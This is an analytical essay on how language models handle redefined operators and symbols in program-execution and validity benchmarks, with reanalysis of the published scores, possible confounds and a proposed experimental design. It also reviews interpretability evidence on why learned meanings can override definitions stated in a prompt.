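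Thimmaiah and colleagues also write in their plain-language summary that only one model stayed reliable. This is a fair description of Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs, but not on the Fuzzer-Generated set, where it gave a wrong final state for more than half of the programs after the swap.

### Results for newer models

The eleven models came out between July 2024 (GPT-4o-mini) and August 2025 (GPT-5-mini). As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results for 2026 frontier models on the PLSemanticsBench final-state task or a close copy of it.

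Current models may no longer fail in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored close to the maximum on the short programs in 2025, so testing a stronger model on them would reveal little. The Fuzzer-Generated programs would be a more informative test.

In the closest follow-up, Marinov and colleagues used the same programs and changed the symbols in the same two ways, but they asked models whether a program breaks a rule instead of what its final state is. They tested open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters.

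A similar change to arithmetic problems has also been tested only on small models. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) redefined +, -, × and / in each of a set of grade-school word problems to make memorised answers useless. Each operator became a weighted combination of its two numbers, so that a + b might mean 2a + 3b, and the prompt stated the new definitions.

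The four models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters. After training on written solutions that used the new definitions, they solved between 8% and 37% of the test problems. The best result, 44%, came from having the model only set up the calculation and software carry it out. The main results don't include matching scores for the usual operators, so they don't show how much the redefinition lowered accuracy.

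Some evidence on larger commercial models comes from single questions. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) describes "trap questions" for Claude, GPT and Gemini models, several of which redefine a logical operator. In one, the prompt defines AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B", and asks the model to simplify an expression containing it. Claude applied the definition, while GPT and Gemini answered as if AB had its usual meaning. In another, the prompt gives a new definition of NAND, which normally means "not both". GPT accepted the definition, while Claude rejected it in favour of the usual one. These examples show that larger models can also override a stated definition, but not how often, and none involves running a program.

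A recent model can also lose accuracy on program execution when all symbols keep their usual meanings. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored nearly perfectly on CRUXEval but became markedly less reliable when they altered the inputs. DeepSeek's R1 models were less accurate on that test but more stable. GPT-5.2's result doesn't involve redefined operators, so it doesn't show how the model would do in the swap condition.

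## A simpler question: does the program break a rule?

A model can give a wrong final state because it used the old meaning of a symbol or because it lost track of a value during a long run. In a study published in October 2026, Marinov and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a task that needs a much shorter answer, Program Executability Prediction (PrEx). The model predicts only whether a program runs without error under the supplied rules and, if not, which rule describes the error. If the earlier failures came mainly from the length of the task, models should do much better on PrEx, even when the symbols change.

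A model can often tell whether a program violates a rule without tracing the whole execution. To find a `break` statement outside a loop, for example, it only has to check where the loops begin and end.

### Five planted errors

The programs come from PLSemanticsBench. Marinov and colleagues excluded one program because its prompt was too long for some of the models, which left 491. They then used software to make five invalid versions of each program, each with a different error. The table shows the changes to a short program that sets a to 3045 and b to 1078 and stores their sum in ans.

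| Planted error | Change to the program | Small-step rule | K rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| break outside a loop | adds break between two assignments | 73 | 34 |
| continue outside a loop | adds continue before the first assignment | 76 | 31 |
| Division by zero | a = (3045 / 0) | 19 | 7 |
| Remainder of a division by zero | sets ans to 0, then a = (3045 % ans) | 23 | 9 |
| Undeclared variable | ans = (y + b), with no declaration of y | 2 | 2 |

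The full set has 2,946 programs. The six possible outcomes (valid, or one of the five errors) are equally common, so a model that called every program valid would score 16.7%. For an invalid program, an answer counts as correct only if it also cites the right rule number.

The nine open-weight models are four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, three sizes of Mistral AI's Ministral 3, and DS-Qwen 14B and 32B, which Thimmaiah and colleagues had also tested on final states. The Qwen2.5-Coder and Ministral models answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. Each score is the average of three runs.

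### Results on short programs

The next table gives accuracy on the Human-Written programs for five of the nine models.

| Model | K rules: standard | K rules: swap | K rules: new symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen 14B | 91% | 69% | 81% | 92% | 71% | 61% |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct | 90% | 75% | 32% | 87% | 78% | 45% |
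| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99% | 79% | 91% | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, direct | 45% | 22% | 6% | 55% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct | 70% | 57% | 39% | 92% | 71% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99% | 81% | 72% | 97% | 78% | 68% |

After the swap, scores are far higher on this task than on the final-state task. With small-step rules, DS-Qwen 32B judged 71% of the programs correctly but predicted only 3% of the final states. DS-Qwen 14B also scored 71%, compared with 2% on final states.

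Across all models and both notations, the swap lowered accuracy by a median of 19 percentage points, and new symbols lowered it by 32. In the final-state task, the swap had almost always lowered accuracy more than new symbols had.

The strongest models Marinov and colleagues tested don't fit their description of the new-symbol condition as consistently harder. DS-Qwen 32B lost more accuracy from the swap in both notations, and so did Ministral 3 14B with step-by-step reasoning. Overall, the swap caused the larger drop in 6 of 32 comparisons. Part of the reversal therefore comes from the choice of models. Many of the results are for small models that answered directly and did very badly with new symbols. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 6% with K rules, less than it would have scored by calling every program valid.

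The task itself also explains part of the reversal. One wrong operation can make the final state wrong, but a model can usually find a planted error without knowing what most of the operators do. The swap changes only one of the five planted errors, division by zero.

When a program uses new symbols, a model looking for a break outside a loop must first learn which symbol means break and which symbols open a loop. This is hard to infer from context, because a symbol alone on a line could mean break, continue or halt.

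The results for individual error types fit this explanation. With new symbols, accuracy fell most for misplaced break and continue commands. For the swapped symbols, Marinov and colleagues instead highlight division by zero and suggest that the models were biased toward the usual meaning of division.

### Why strong models score about 80% after the swap

The strong models' scores after the swap are surprisingly similar. In 15 cases, a model scored at least 90% under the standard rules, and after the swap all 15 scores lie between 69% and 81%. With new symbols, scores for the same models and notations range from 32% to 98%.

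Division by zero may explain most of this pattern. It is one of six equally common outcomes, so a model that misses every division by zero and nothing else would score 83.3%. Several models come close to that. With K rules, four models scored 99% in the standard condition and between 77% and 81% after the swap. Missing every division by zero would account for about 16.5 points of their drops of 18 to 22 points.

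A model could also miss all of these errors by relying on the symbols' usual meanings. Marinov and colleagues write that the swap condition uses "modified programs with swapped symbols", so the planted division should appear as 3045 * 0, with the rules defining * as division. A model that treats * as multiplication would find no error in that line and call the program valid, which is a prior-consistent error.

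This explanation is an inference from the overall scores, and the published results by error type only partly support it. The paper's chart of those results covers only the small-step rules and has no printed values. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero falls after the swap, but they don't report that it falls to zero.

Their error counts are also consistent with the explanation. The two notations together contain 324 swapped Human-Written programs with a planted division by zero. Across all conditions, DS-Qwen 32B called 549 invalid Human-Written programs valid. All 324 could be among them, but the paper doesn't break down the 549 by error type.

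Missing every case of one outcome doesn't explain some of the scores. DS-Qwen 32B lost 27 points with small-step rules, so it must have made other mistakes too. Ministral 3 14B lost only 9 points with small-step rules when it answered directly. It either recognised some of the swapped divisions or had already missed many divisions by zero in the standard condition.

Step-by-step reasoning had a similar limit. With K rules, it raised Ministral 3 14B's score from 32% to 91% with new symbols, but only from 75% to 79% with swapped ones. In the final-state task, reasoning also helped with new symbols but not with swapped ones.

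A labelling mistake could produce the same scores. If the swap had changed the rules but not the program, 3045 / 0 would mean 3045 times 0, the program would be valid, and a model that followed the rules would be marked wrong. The description of the modified programs suggests that this didn't happen, but the paper doesn't show a swapped program, and the procedure that inserted the errors also produced the answer key. Checking the released dataset would settle the question.

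### Longer programs

If missed divisions by zero cause most of the drop, program length should matter little, whereas occasional lapses would add up over a long program. The swap lowered DS-Qwen 32B's accuracy on the longer LLM-Translated programs by 23 points with K rules and 27 with small-step rules, compared with 22 and 27 on the short programs. Ministral 3 8B with step-by-step reasoning lost 18 points in both notations, slightly less than on the short programs.

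The results differ on the Fuzzer-Generated programs, where the swap lowered DS-Qwen 32B's accuracy by 31 points with K rules and 33 with small-step rules, about twice what a single outcome contributes to the score. New symbols lowered it by 21 and 33 points, respectively.

The three strongest models also each rejected 35% to 46% of the valid programs in this set (341 to 453 of 984, totaled across the six combinations of notation and condition).

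Learned meanings could have caused some of these false alarms. The fuzzer picks whole numbers from 0 to 9 for its arithmetic, so some programs may multiply by zero. After the swap, such a line would contain `/ 0` and look like a division by zero to a model that used the usual meaning of `/`. The published counts combine all the conditions, so they can't show how often this happened.

The answer key may also be less reliable for these programs. Under the rules, an error occurs only if execution reaches it, and much of the code in this set never runs. Marinov and colleagues don't report running the changed programs to confirm that each planted error takes effect. If some errors are in unused code, a model that correctly calls those programs valid would get no credit.

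### The right error with the wrong number

The scoring treats a model that finds the error but cites the wrong rule the same as one that calls the program valid. In one example, a five-line program sets ans to 0 and then computes 156 % ans. DS-Qwen 32B correctly explained that the program takes a remainder after division by zero, but it cited small-step rule 24, which covers the minus sign in front of a single number, instead of rule 23. The answer counted as wrong.

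In another five-line program, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B flagged a continue command outside a loop but cited the rule for break. This is a more serious mistake than being off by one number, since the two commands do different things. Still, the model correctly classified the program as invalid, and the rule it cited was closely related to the right one.

On short programs, the three strongest models each cited a wrong rule for an invalid program between 63 and 169 times in 5,832 answers. Counting all of these answers as correct would raise average accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. In most of their other mistakes, the models called an invalid program valid.

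The effect could be much larger on the Fuzzer-Generated set, where wrong rule numbers make up 10% to 17% of all answers. It isn't clear how many of these are near misses, because Marinov and colleagues read only the two shortest failures for each model and condition, all from the Human-Written set. A second score for naming the right type of error would show how much accuracy the models lose by citing the wrong number.

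The scoring problem weakens one part of the paper's conclusion, that models rely on learned priors instead of systematically applying the supplied rules. A model that finds the error but cites the next rule in the list has misapplied the rules, and learned meanings don't explain that mistake. A large drop with new symbols isn't direct evidence of reliance on priors either, because those symbols have no familiar meanings.

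The same is true of most errors the models missed in the standard condition. Marinov and colleagues suggest that models often treat translated code as executable because it looks like C, even when it violates the rules of C\*. But a C compiler also rejects undeclared variables and break or continue statements outside a loop, and division by zero has no defined result in C. A model that relied on what it knew about C should have caught these errors.

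The failure on swapped division is therefore the best evidence for learned priors in this study. If the strong models miss nearly all of those errors, the length of the task can't be the main reason. The model has to apply one new meaning to one line, sometimes in a program of only five or six lines, and answer with a verdict and a rule number. The much higher overall scores would then mostly reflect how rarely the validity task depends on a swapped operator, not a better ability to override its usual meaning.

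## Other causes of the drop, and the controls for them

A model's score could fall after a swap for reasons that have little to do with the old meaning of +. The model might be unable to read formal rules, the rules might be unclear, or the model might reproduce a program's published output from memory instead of working it out. The existing experiments rule out only some of these explanations, partly because Thimmaiah and colleagues print the standard rules but not the swapped ones.

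### Can the models read the rules?

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether the model understands the rules by using separate questions that don't involve running a program. In one kind, the model reads a plain-English description and picks the matching rule from five. In the other, it reads a rule and picks the matching description. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The wrong options were chosen to be as close as possible to the right one. When the right answer is the small-step rule that computes a sum, two wrong options are the rules that evaluate the left and right sides of the same + expression, and the other two are rules for other arithmetic operators, such as subtraction. An unrelated rule, such as one about loops, appears only when there aren't enough related ones.

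Most models scored close to 100% in every condition, including the swap, but Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored about 80% to 90%. Misreading single rules therefore can't explain why DS-Qwen 32B failed on nearly every swapped program. It is also a poor explanation for the two weaker models. With K rules and step-by-step reasoning, the swap lowered GPT-4o-mini's final-state accuracy by 76 points, far more than a modest rate of misreading would cause.

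The checks are easier than execution, partly because each question presents only a few rules, whereas a model executing a program must repeatedly choose the right one from 36 or 78. A model may also be able to answer without using the symbol's new meaning. The small-step rule for the left side of a + expression has a different form from the rule that computes the sum, so a model can often distinguish them without using the arithmetic. If a description names the symbol +, the model can match it to a rule that contains +.

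A more direct check would be to give the model all the swapped rules and ask for the value of 10 + 4. If it answers 14, it has missed or overridden the new rule, and program length did not cause the error.

### Rare letters and tokens

The rare letters in the new-symbol condition may each take several tokens, which could lower accuracy by itself. The swap condition uses only familiar characters.

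Token splitting can't explain the drop after a swap. It could only lower scores in the new-symbol condition, so removing it would widen the gap between the two conditions and strengthen the case that learned meanings interfere.

Thimmaiah and colleagues nevertheless checked by replacing the letters with symbols that GPT-4o-mini represents as one token each and rerunning the final-state task on the Human-Written programs.

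| GPT-4o-mini with new symbols | Original letters | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Small-step rules, direct answer | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Small-step rules, step by step | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| K rules, direct answer | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| K rules, step by step | 18.1% | 16.9% |

Accuracy fell slightly in all four cases. The main problem is that the test used only one model, GPT-4o-mini. It is a weak model for this test, but its low scores left plenty of room for improvement. DS-Qwen 32B scored 77% with the original letters and small-step rules, and some of its remaining errors could still come from token splitting.

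The rerun also doesn't match the main results. With K rules, the original letters and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini scored 38% in the main experiment but only 18.1% in the rerun, although Thimmaiah and colleagues say the prompts and scoring were the same. This unexplained difference of about 20 points is much larger than any effect of the new symbols.

Marinov and colleagues avoided token splitting by using single-token symbols for all of their new-symbol tests. Their models still lost a median of 32 points on the validity task, so a large drop doesn't require token splitting. The strongest models often lost much less, and DS-Qwen 32B lost only one point with K rules.

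### Chance

DS-Qwen 32B had the largest standard deviation across runs, 5.2 points, in the swap condition with K rules, where it averaged 21%. The standard deviation measures how much the score changes when the same model answers the same prompts again. Using different programs could also change the score. With 162 programs, the usual 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way for a score near 50% and about 3 points for a score near 3%.

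Both sources of chance matter only for small differences. With K rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% after the swap and 94% with new symbols. The gap is only about five programs, so there is little reason to think the swap was easier for the model.

Thimmaiah and colleagues report standard deviations only for the seven reasoning models. The mismatch in GPT-4o-mini's scores suggests that results for the ordinary models may be less repeatable. But even a 20-point error would leave most of GPT-4o-mini's 76-point drop unexplained.

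### One sign with two jobs

The printed small-step rule for addition uses the same sign as a program symbol below the bar and as ordinary addition above it. This causes no problem in the standard condition, where the program symbol also means addition.

After the swap, the rule for + should have a minus sign above the bar, v₃ = v₁ - v₂. A reader who has just learned that - now means addition could apply the new meaning there too, and get 14 for 10 + 4 instead of 6. A reader who ignored the swap would also get 14, so a prior-consistent error could come from applying the new meanings too widely.

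K rules avoid this confusion by writing ordinary addition as +Int. If unclear rules were the main cause of the drop, models should do much better with swapped K rules than with swapped small-step rules.

QwQ 32B did better with K rules, scoring 71% compared with 7% with the other notation, and DS-Qwen 32B improved from 3% to 21%. But o3-mini did worse with K rules, at 41% compared with 63%, and GPT-5-mini scored 79% with both. Six of the eleven models scored 8% or less even with K rules, although those that didn't reason by default were asked to reason step by step. The average drop was also nearly the same with both notations, so the double use of signs explains little of the overall effect.

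Gemini scored 98% with the swapped small-step rules. No model could have scored so high if the rules had been impossible to interpret correctly, or if the interpreter had produced wrong answers for them. The rules may still have been confusing enough to mislead a weaker model.

Ambiguity is a plausible explanation for QwQ's drop, but so are other differences between the notations. They differ in familiarity and number of rules, which affects models even when symbols keep their usual meanings. Thimmaiah and colleagues grouped the models by which program features predicted their errors in the standard condition, and most of the results with step-by-step reasoning separated by notation. With K rules, the models were more sensitive to the number of steps and assignments in a run.

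Errors on individual operators could help show whether ambiguous notation misled QwQ. In the printed rules, +, -, \*, /, < and > appear both as program symbols and as ordinary mathematical signs. The equality and logical operators are unambiguous because the conditions above the bar use different signs, such as ≠ for != and ∧ for &&. If ambiguity misled QwQ, it should have handled && and != much better than + and <. A simpler test would replace v₃ = v₁ - v₂ with "v₃ is the result of subtracting v₂ from v₁" and run the swap condition again.

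The swapped rules that the models received may already be clearer than the versions printed in the paper. Thimmaiah and colleagues show a sample record from the dataset whose semantics text begins by defining ℤ as the set of integers. Similar definitions could also explain which signs stand for ordinary arithmetic, but the sample ends before any rule appears.

### Recalled outputs and rewritten programs

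The Human-Written programs come from published exercises, so a model may have seen in training that the sum of the even numbers from 3 to 8 is 18, and could give this answer without running the program. This could help or hurt in the swap condition, depending on a detail that the published descriptions leave unclear.

There are two ways to carry out a swap. The researchers can leave the program's text as it is, so that new rules produce a new result. Or they can rewrite the text to match the new rules, replacing each + with - and each < with >, so that the program still computes what it did before. The short example program has followed the first method so far. Under the second, it would look like this:

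```
a = 10;
b = 4;
c = a - b;
if (c > b) { ans = a / b; } else { ans = a + b; }
```

With - defined as addition, the third line stores 14 in c. The condition now tests whether 14 is less than 4, which is false, so the else branch subtracts 4 from 10. The run ends with c = 14 and ans = 6, as the original does. A reader who relies on the usual meanings gets c = 6, takes the first branch and ends with ans = 2.

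| | Text unchanged | Text rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values of c and ans | 6 and 2 | 14 and 6 |
| Values if the reader uses the usual meanings | 14 and 6 | 6 and 2 |
| Result of recalling the original output | usually wrong | right |

Thimmaiah and colleagues write in their related-work discussion that the programs "remain syntactically identical" while the rules change, but most of the other evidence suggests that the programs were rewritten. The 2025 version of the paper uses separate notation for the standard programs and the programs in each changed condition, and describes transforming the programs along with their semantics. The dataset's sample record has one field for the program and another for a "mutated-program", and lists the swap as the mutation type. Marinov and colleagues' description of their own swapped programs is also consistent with rewriting.

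The prompt's worked example also gives the model evidence about what the operators mean. Its template has a placeholder for the addition operator and a fixed answer of 33 for 10 and 23. If the placeholder becomes a minus sign after the swap, the example is correct and shows the model that - now means addition. If it stayed a plus sign, the example would contradict the rules and encourage the model to keep the usual meaning, which could also cause failures.

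Leaving the text unchanged would also cause problems in the Fuzzer-Generated programs, because the counters that stop their loops depend on the usual meanings of the operators. One printed program also contains the expression 0 \* 0, which would become a division of zero by zero if a run reached it. Rewriting the text keeps these programs working as before.

Together, these points make rewriting much more likely, and the sentence about identical programs may be a simplification. Thimmaiah and colleagues published separate data files for the standard and changed conditions, so comparing the program field in both files for one swapped program that contains an operator would settle the question.

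If the evaluators rewrote the programs to suit the new definitions, some of the swap's apparent side effects disappear. The loop that adds even numbers then still runs six times, so a reader who follows the new rules does as much work as in the standard condition. A reader who relies on the usual meanings never enters the loop and reports a sum of 0.

Recall of the published output couldn't cause the drop, because a model that had memorized it would get the sum right in all three conditions. Low scores after the swap would suggest that the models weren't relying much on memorized outputs.

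If the text stayed the same, recall would be a serious alternative explanation. A model that remembered the answer 18 would be right in the standard condition and with new symbols, but wrong after the swap. This is the same pattern that seems to show interference from the symbols' usual meanings.

Two other facts limit the role of recall, whichever method the researchers used. First, a published test contains only the program's output, while the final-state task requires the final value of every variable. In the even-numbers program, the model must also report that the loop counter ends at 9, which isn't in the test. Second, accuracy also falls on the Fuzzer-Generated programs, which have no published outputs to recall.

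### Occasional lapses or complete neglect

A final-state score of 3% suggests that a model almost never uses the new meanings, but occasional lapses could produce it too. If the model follows the new rule with probability q each time it meets a swapped operator, independently of the other times, and every lapse affects the result, then its chance of getting through n operations without a lapse is:

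$$P(\text{no lapse}) = q^n$$

This formula gave the earlier example of 36% accuracy over twenty operators at q = 0.95. We can also use it to estimate q from a model's results. With small-step rules, DS-Qwen 32B kept about 3% of its correct answers after the swap, which corresponds to a q of about 0.84 over twenty operations. A model that followed the new rules five times out of six could therefore score as badly as DS-Qwen did.

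Alternatively, a model may either apply or ignore the new meanings throughout a program. GPT-5-mini's 79% after the swap would then mean that it applied them in about four programs out of five and ignored them entirely in the rest. Occasional lapses within a program would instead suggest that the model can follow the new rules but doesn't do so reliably.

The two accounts predict different results for longer programs. If lapses are independent from one operation to the next, the share of correct answers that a model keeps should fall quickly as the number of operations grows. If the model instead follows or ignores the new definitions for a whole program at a time, the share should stay about the same.

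The published results allow a rough test. The median Human-Written program executes 9 assignments and the median LLM-Translated program executes 62, about 6.9 times as many. For each set, the share of accuracy kept is the accuracy after the swap divided by the accuracy in the standard condition. If swapped operations increase in the same proportion as assignments, the share kept on the LLM-Translated set should be the Human-Written share raised to the power of 6.9. The table compares this prediction with the actual share.

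| Model and notation | Human-Written: share kept | LLM-Translated: predicted from independent lapses | LLM-Translated: actual share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B, K rules | 72% | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini, K rules | 80% | 21% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, K rules | 97% | 81% | 90% |
| QwQ 32B, small-step | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini, small-step | 79% | 20% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, small-step | 99% | 93% | 93% |

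Only the results for Gemini with small-step rules fit independent lapses at a constant rate. GPT-5-mini's results are much closer to the other account. With K rules, it kept almost exactly the same share of its correct answers on programs that execute nearly seven times as many assignments. In the programs it failed, its share of correct variables was also similar to that of models that hardly ever followed the new rules. QwQ's results with K rules fall between the two predictions.

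This test is crude because it uses assignments as a stand-in for swapped operations. Programs within each set also vary widely in length, so the shorter ones can keep the average above a prediction based on medians. The calculation assumes that swapped programs run for as long as the originals, which is true if the researchers rewrote the text but often false if they didn't. Still, these problems would have to be large to explain the gap between the predicted 21% and the actual 79%.

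DS-Llama 70B and DS-Qwen 14B each scored the same in all three runs with swapped small-step rules, which provides a little more evidence. If every program had the same 2% chance of success in each run, a given model would get three identical totals only about 3% of the time. More likely, the same few programs succeeded each time. However, programs with only one or two swapped operations would also succeed fairly consistently if the errors were lapses, so this doesn't settle the question.

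The models' wrong answers would be much better evidence. A model that ignores the new meanings for a whole program will usually give the final state that the usual meanings produce. A model with q = 0.84 will almost never give that state on a program with twenty swapped operations, because it would have to lapse on all twenty. Its wrong answers should reflect a mix of old and new meanings and often differ from one run to the next. The chains of thought could also show where the first lapse occurs.

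Thimmaiah and colleagues don't report how many of the failed answers they read matched the usual meanings exactly.

### Failures without a conflict

Some models fail on long programs even when every symbol has its usual meaning. Learned meanings can't cause these failures, because those meanings match the rules in the prompt.

In the rule-choice task, Thimmaiah and colleagues calculated how often each type of rule was the first mistake in an incorrect answer. With small-step rules, many models often went wrong on assignments in all three conditions. The swap can't explain this, because = means the same thing before and after it. A more likely reason is that small-step semantics divide an assignment among several rules. These mistakes were rare with K rules, where a successful assignment needs only one rule.

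Subtracting the score after the swap from the standard score accounts for errors of this kind only if they are equally common before and after the swap, and they may not be. A model that can barely keep track of a long program may fail when it also has to look up each operator's meaning, even if the old meanings don't interfere.

The new-symbol condition controls for much of this extra work. With K rules on the Human-Written programs, o3-mini's score fell from 100% to 84% with new symbols and to 41% after the swap. Extra work could account for the first 16 points but is a poor explanation for the other 43, especially since the new-symbol condition changes more of the program.

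On the Fuzzer-Generated programs, extra work matters more. GPT-5-mini kept only 27% of its correct answers after the swap with K rules, but it also kept only 45% with new symbols. So it lost more than half of its correct answers with new symbols, even though old and new meanings didn't conflict. Learned priors probably still contributed, but the 37-point drop after the swap shouldn't be attributed entirely to them.

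The comparison is least informative for the weakest models. Unfamiliar definitions alone make them get most answers wrong, so a conflict with the symbols' learned meanings can't lower their scores much further.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would change the symbols and the operations independently, using the four conditions below. These would avoid the other differences between the existing swap and new-symbol conditions. The invented operation is like those Senatorov and colleagues used in their arithmetic problems.

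| | Familiar operation | Invented operation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar symbol | a + b means a - b | a + b means 2a + 3b |
| New symbol | a ★ b means a - b | a ★ b means 2a + 3b |

The two conditions in each column have the same rules, steps and correct answers, and differ only in whether the symbol has a familiar meaning that conflicts with the rule. If + lowers accuracy more than ★ does, the conflict is the likely cause. Comparing the columns shows how much harder it is for the model to carry out an unfamiliar operation.

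A model also couldn't do well with ★ by guessing the usual operation from context, as it often can in the existing new-symbol condition.

The programs should be short enough that models can run the standard versions almost perfectly, and random and newly generated so that models have no outputs to remember. Each new symbol should be a single token in every model tested. The rules should describe ordinary arithmetic in words, or use distinct signs such as +Int, to remove the ambiguity in the small-step notation.

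The evaluation should vary the number of redefined operators from one to all twelve, and separately vary how many times a run uses them. Accuracy on programs that use a redefined operator only once estimates q, the probability that the model applies the new meaning on a given use. If q is 0.95 and lapses are independent across uses, accuracy should fall to about 77% at five uses and 36% at twenty. If the model adopts or ignores the new meanings for a whole program, accuracy should be about the same at one, five and twenty uses.

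The researchers should also run every program under both the supplied rules and the usual meanings, and exclude programs that end in the same state either way. They could then count how many wrong answers match the usual meanings exactly, how many mix old and new meanings, and how many match neither. The ★ conditions would show how often a model produces the "usual" answer just by guessing from context. Thimmaiah and colleagues could count the wrong answers in their existing swap results the same way without rerunning any models, if they kept the models' answers.

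## Why a learned meaning can override a stated one

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and both the prompt and the model's training affect which token comes next. If the prompt defines + as subtraction, the definition makes 6 more likely after "10 + 4 =", while training makes 14 more likely. The prompt gives the new definition once or a few times, but the training data contained a vast number of examples of the usual meaning. The same conflict arises at every + in the program.

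### Two influences on one token

At each step, the model computes a score for every token it could write and converts the scores into probabilities. If 6 and 14 are the only serious candidates, the probability of 6 depends on the difference between their scores, $z_6$ and $z_{14}$:

$$P(6) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_6 - z_{14})}}$$

Suppose the definition adds 7 points to the score for 6, and the learned meaning adds 4 points to the score for 14. The difference is 3, so the model writes 6 with a probability of about 95%. If the learned meaning adds 6 points instead of 4, the probability falls to 73%. The chance that the model follows the definition in all of twenty independent operations then falls from about 38% to 0.2%.

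This is a simplification, because a real network doesn't keep separate totals for the prompt and the training data. Some software always picks the token with the highest score, so even a small lead for 6 is enough. But the lead can change from line to line. A common sum such as 10 + 4 is probably more strongly associated with its usual result than 3045 + 1078 is.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the same two sources of information, the model's parameters and the prompt. They use the term "strong prior" for tasks where the two conflict and the model tends to follow its training. They proposed this explanation from test scores, without examining the networks' internals.

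### Evidence from inside a model

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, examined the internal workings of language models using a task they call off-by-one addition. The prompt contains examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and the model must continue 3+3= with 7. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 gave the right answer 86% of the time after 16 examples.

The researchers traced this behaviour to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran the model on off-by-one sums but replaced the output of six heads with what those heads had produced for ordinary sums. Accuracy on the new rule fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the output of six randomly chosen heads had very little effect.

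The experiment shows that the new rule depended on those six heads and that the model could still do ordinary addition without them. Ye and colleagues go further and suggest that the early layers first produce the usual answer, which the heads in later layers then correct. In a separate test on a prompt that only repeats numbers, one head raised the score of the next number up, and another lowered the score of the number being repeated.

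If stated definitions work in a similar way, the model defaults to the usual answer and makes a prior-consistent error when the correction is too weak. But Gemma learned the off-by-one rule from examples, not from a definition. The rule also keeps ordinary addition as its first step, whereas turning + into subtraction requires a different operation. Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of a model running programs with swapped operators.

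*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) offers some related evidence from Llama 3. One of its tasks is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The study read off which output each layer favoured and found that some layers encoded the more common but wrong answer and others did not. This supports the idea that a model can contain information about the right answer and still write the familiar one.

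### Understanding a rule and then breaking it

A model can explain a new rule correctly and still fail to use it, because the two tasks call for different text. When asked "What does + mean here?", a model can easily take the answer from the definition in the prompt, but the most familiar continuation of "10 + 4 =" is 14. This may be why most models did almost perfectly on the comprehension checks by Thimmaiah and colleagues, including some that failed on nearly every swapped program.

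In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics and puzzles. They changed well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. One puzzle adapts Fibonacci's problem about a growing rabbit population but makes the first pair permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated the pair as only temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth.

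To separate misreading from later mistakes, Jang and colleagues had a language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer took account of the changed condition. They then calculated accuracy only for the answers that did. The table compares QwQ 32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length by default. The problems come from AIME, a US mathematics competition, and from the hardest level of the MATH500 benchmark.

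| Problems and model | Took account of the condition | Right answer, when it did |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (34 problems), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 76% | 59% |
| AIME (34 problems), QwQ 32B | 82% | 49% |
| MATH500 (50 problems), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70% | 56% |
| MATH500 (50 problems), QwQ 32B | 71% | 48% |

Both models often gave a wrong answer after taking in the condition. QwQ 32B did so more often, but the differences of 8 to 10 points are not much larger than the reported uncertainties of about 6 to 8 points. Some of the errors may also be ordinary mistakes in hard mathematics.

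The researchers therefore measured the share of paragraphs in each answer that resembled the solution to the original problem more than the solution to the changed one. In reasoning models' wrong answers, this share grew as the reasoning went on. Accuracy dropped sharply once the share passed about 40%. This pattern fits models gradually returning to the familiar solution, but a model that has already gone wrong for another reason might also write more text that resembles it.

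### Text that comes after the definition

Text that follows a definition can weaken the definition's effect on the model. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one common word as another. They used 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words and measured how probable each word was as the next word in an unfinished sentence.

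They illustrate the results with the words "letter" and "mouse". If the prompt says to interpret "letter" as "mouse", the intended ending of "The cat chased the tiny gray" becomes "letter". On average, the definition raised the probability of the intended word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%. (The ordinary word started at only 18% because many other words could also complete the sentence.)

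The researchers then added a sentence between the definition and the unfinished sentence. A sentence that used "mouse" in its ordinary sense, such as one about a mouse eating crumbs, made "mouse" the more likely ending again. A sentence that put "mouse" where "letter" would normally go had a similar effect. But a sentence that used "letter" as the definition required changed very little. Without a definition in the prompt, the extra sentences also had little effect.

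Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model combined the definition with later evidence of how the words were used, instead of applying it as a fixed rule. They acknowledge they haven't identified the mechanism. The instruction is also slightly ambiguous, since it tells the model how to interpret a word but the test measures which word the model writes. They tested only one model and didn't let it reason before answering.

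If redefined operators behave in the same way, a single lapse could lead to more. A model bases each new token on the text so far, including what it has written itself. Once it has written "10 + 4 = 14", its reasoning contains an example of + with its usual meaning, placed after the definition. The model would then be less likely to follow the new rule for the rest of the program. This could explain why GPT-5-mini's results looked as if it either followed or ignored the new meanings for a whole program, but nobody has tested this. One test would be to insert a single correct or incorrect line into the model's reasoning and see whether the lines that follow change.

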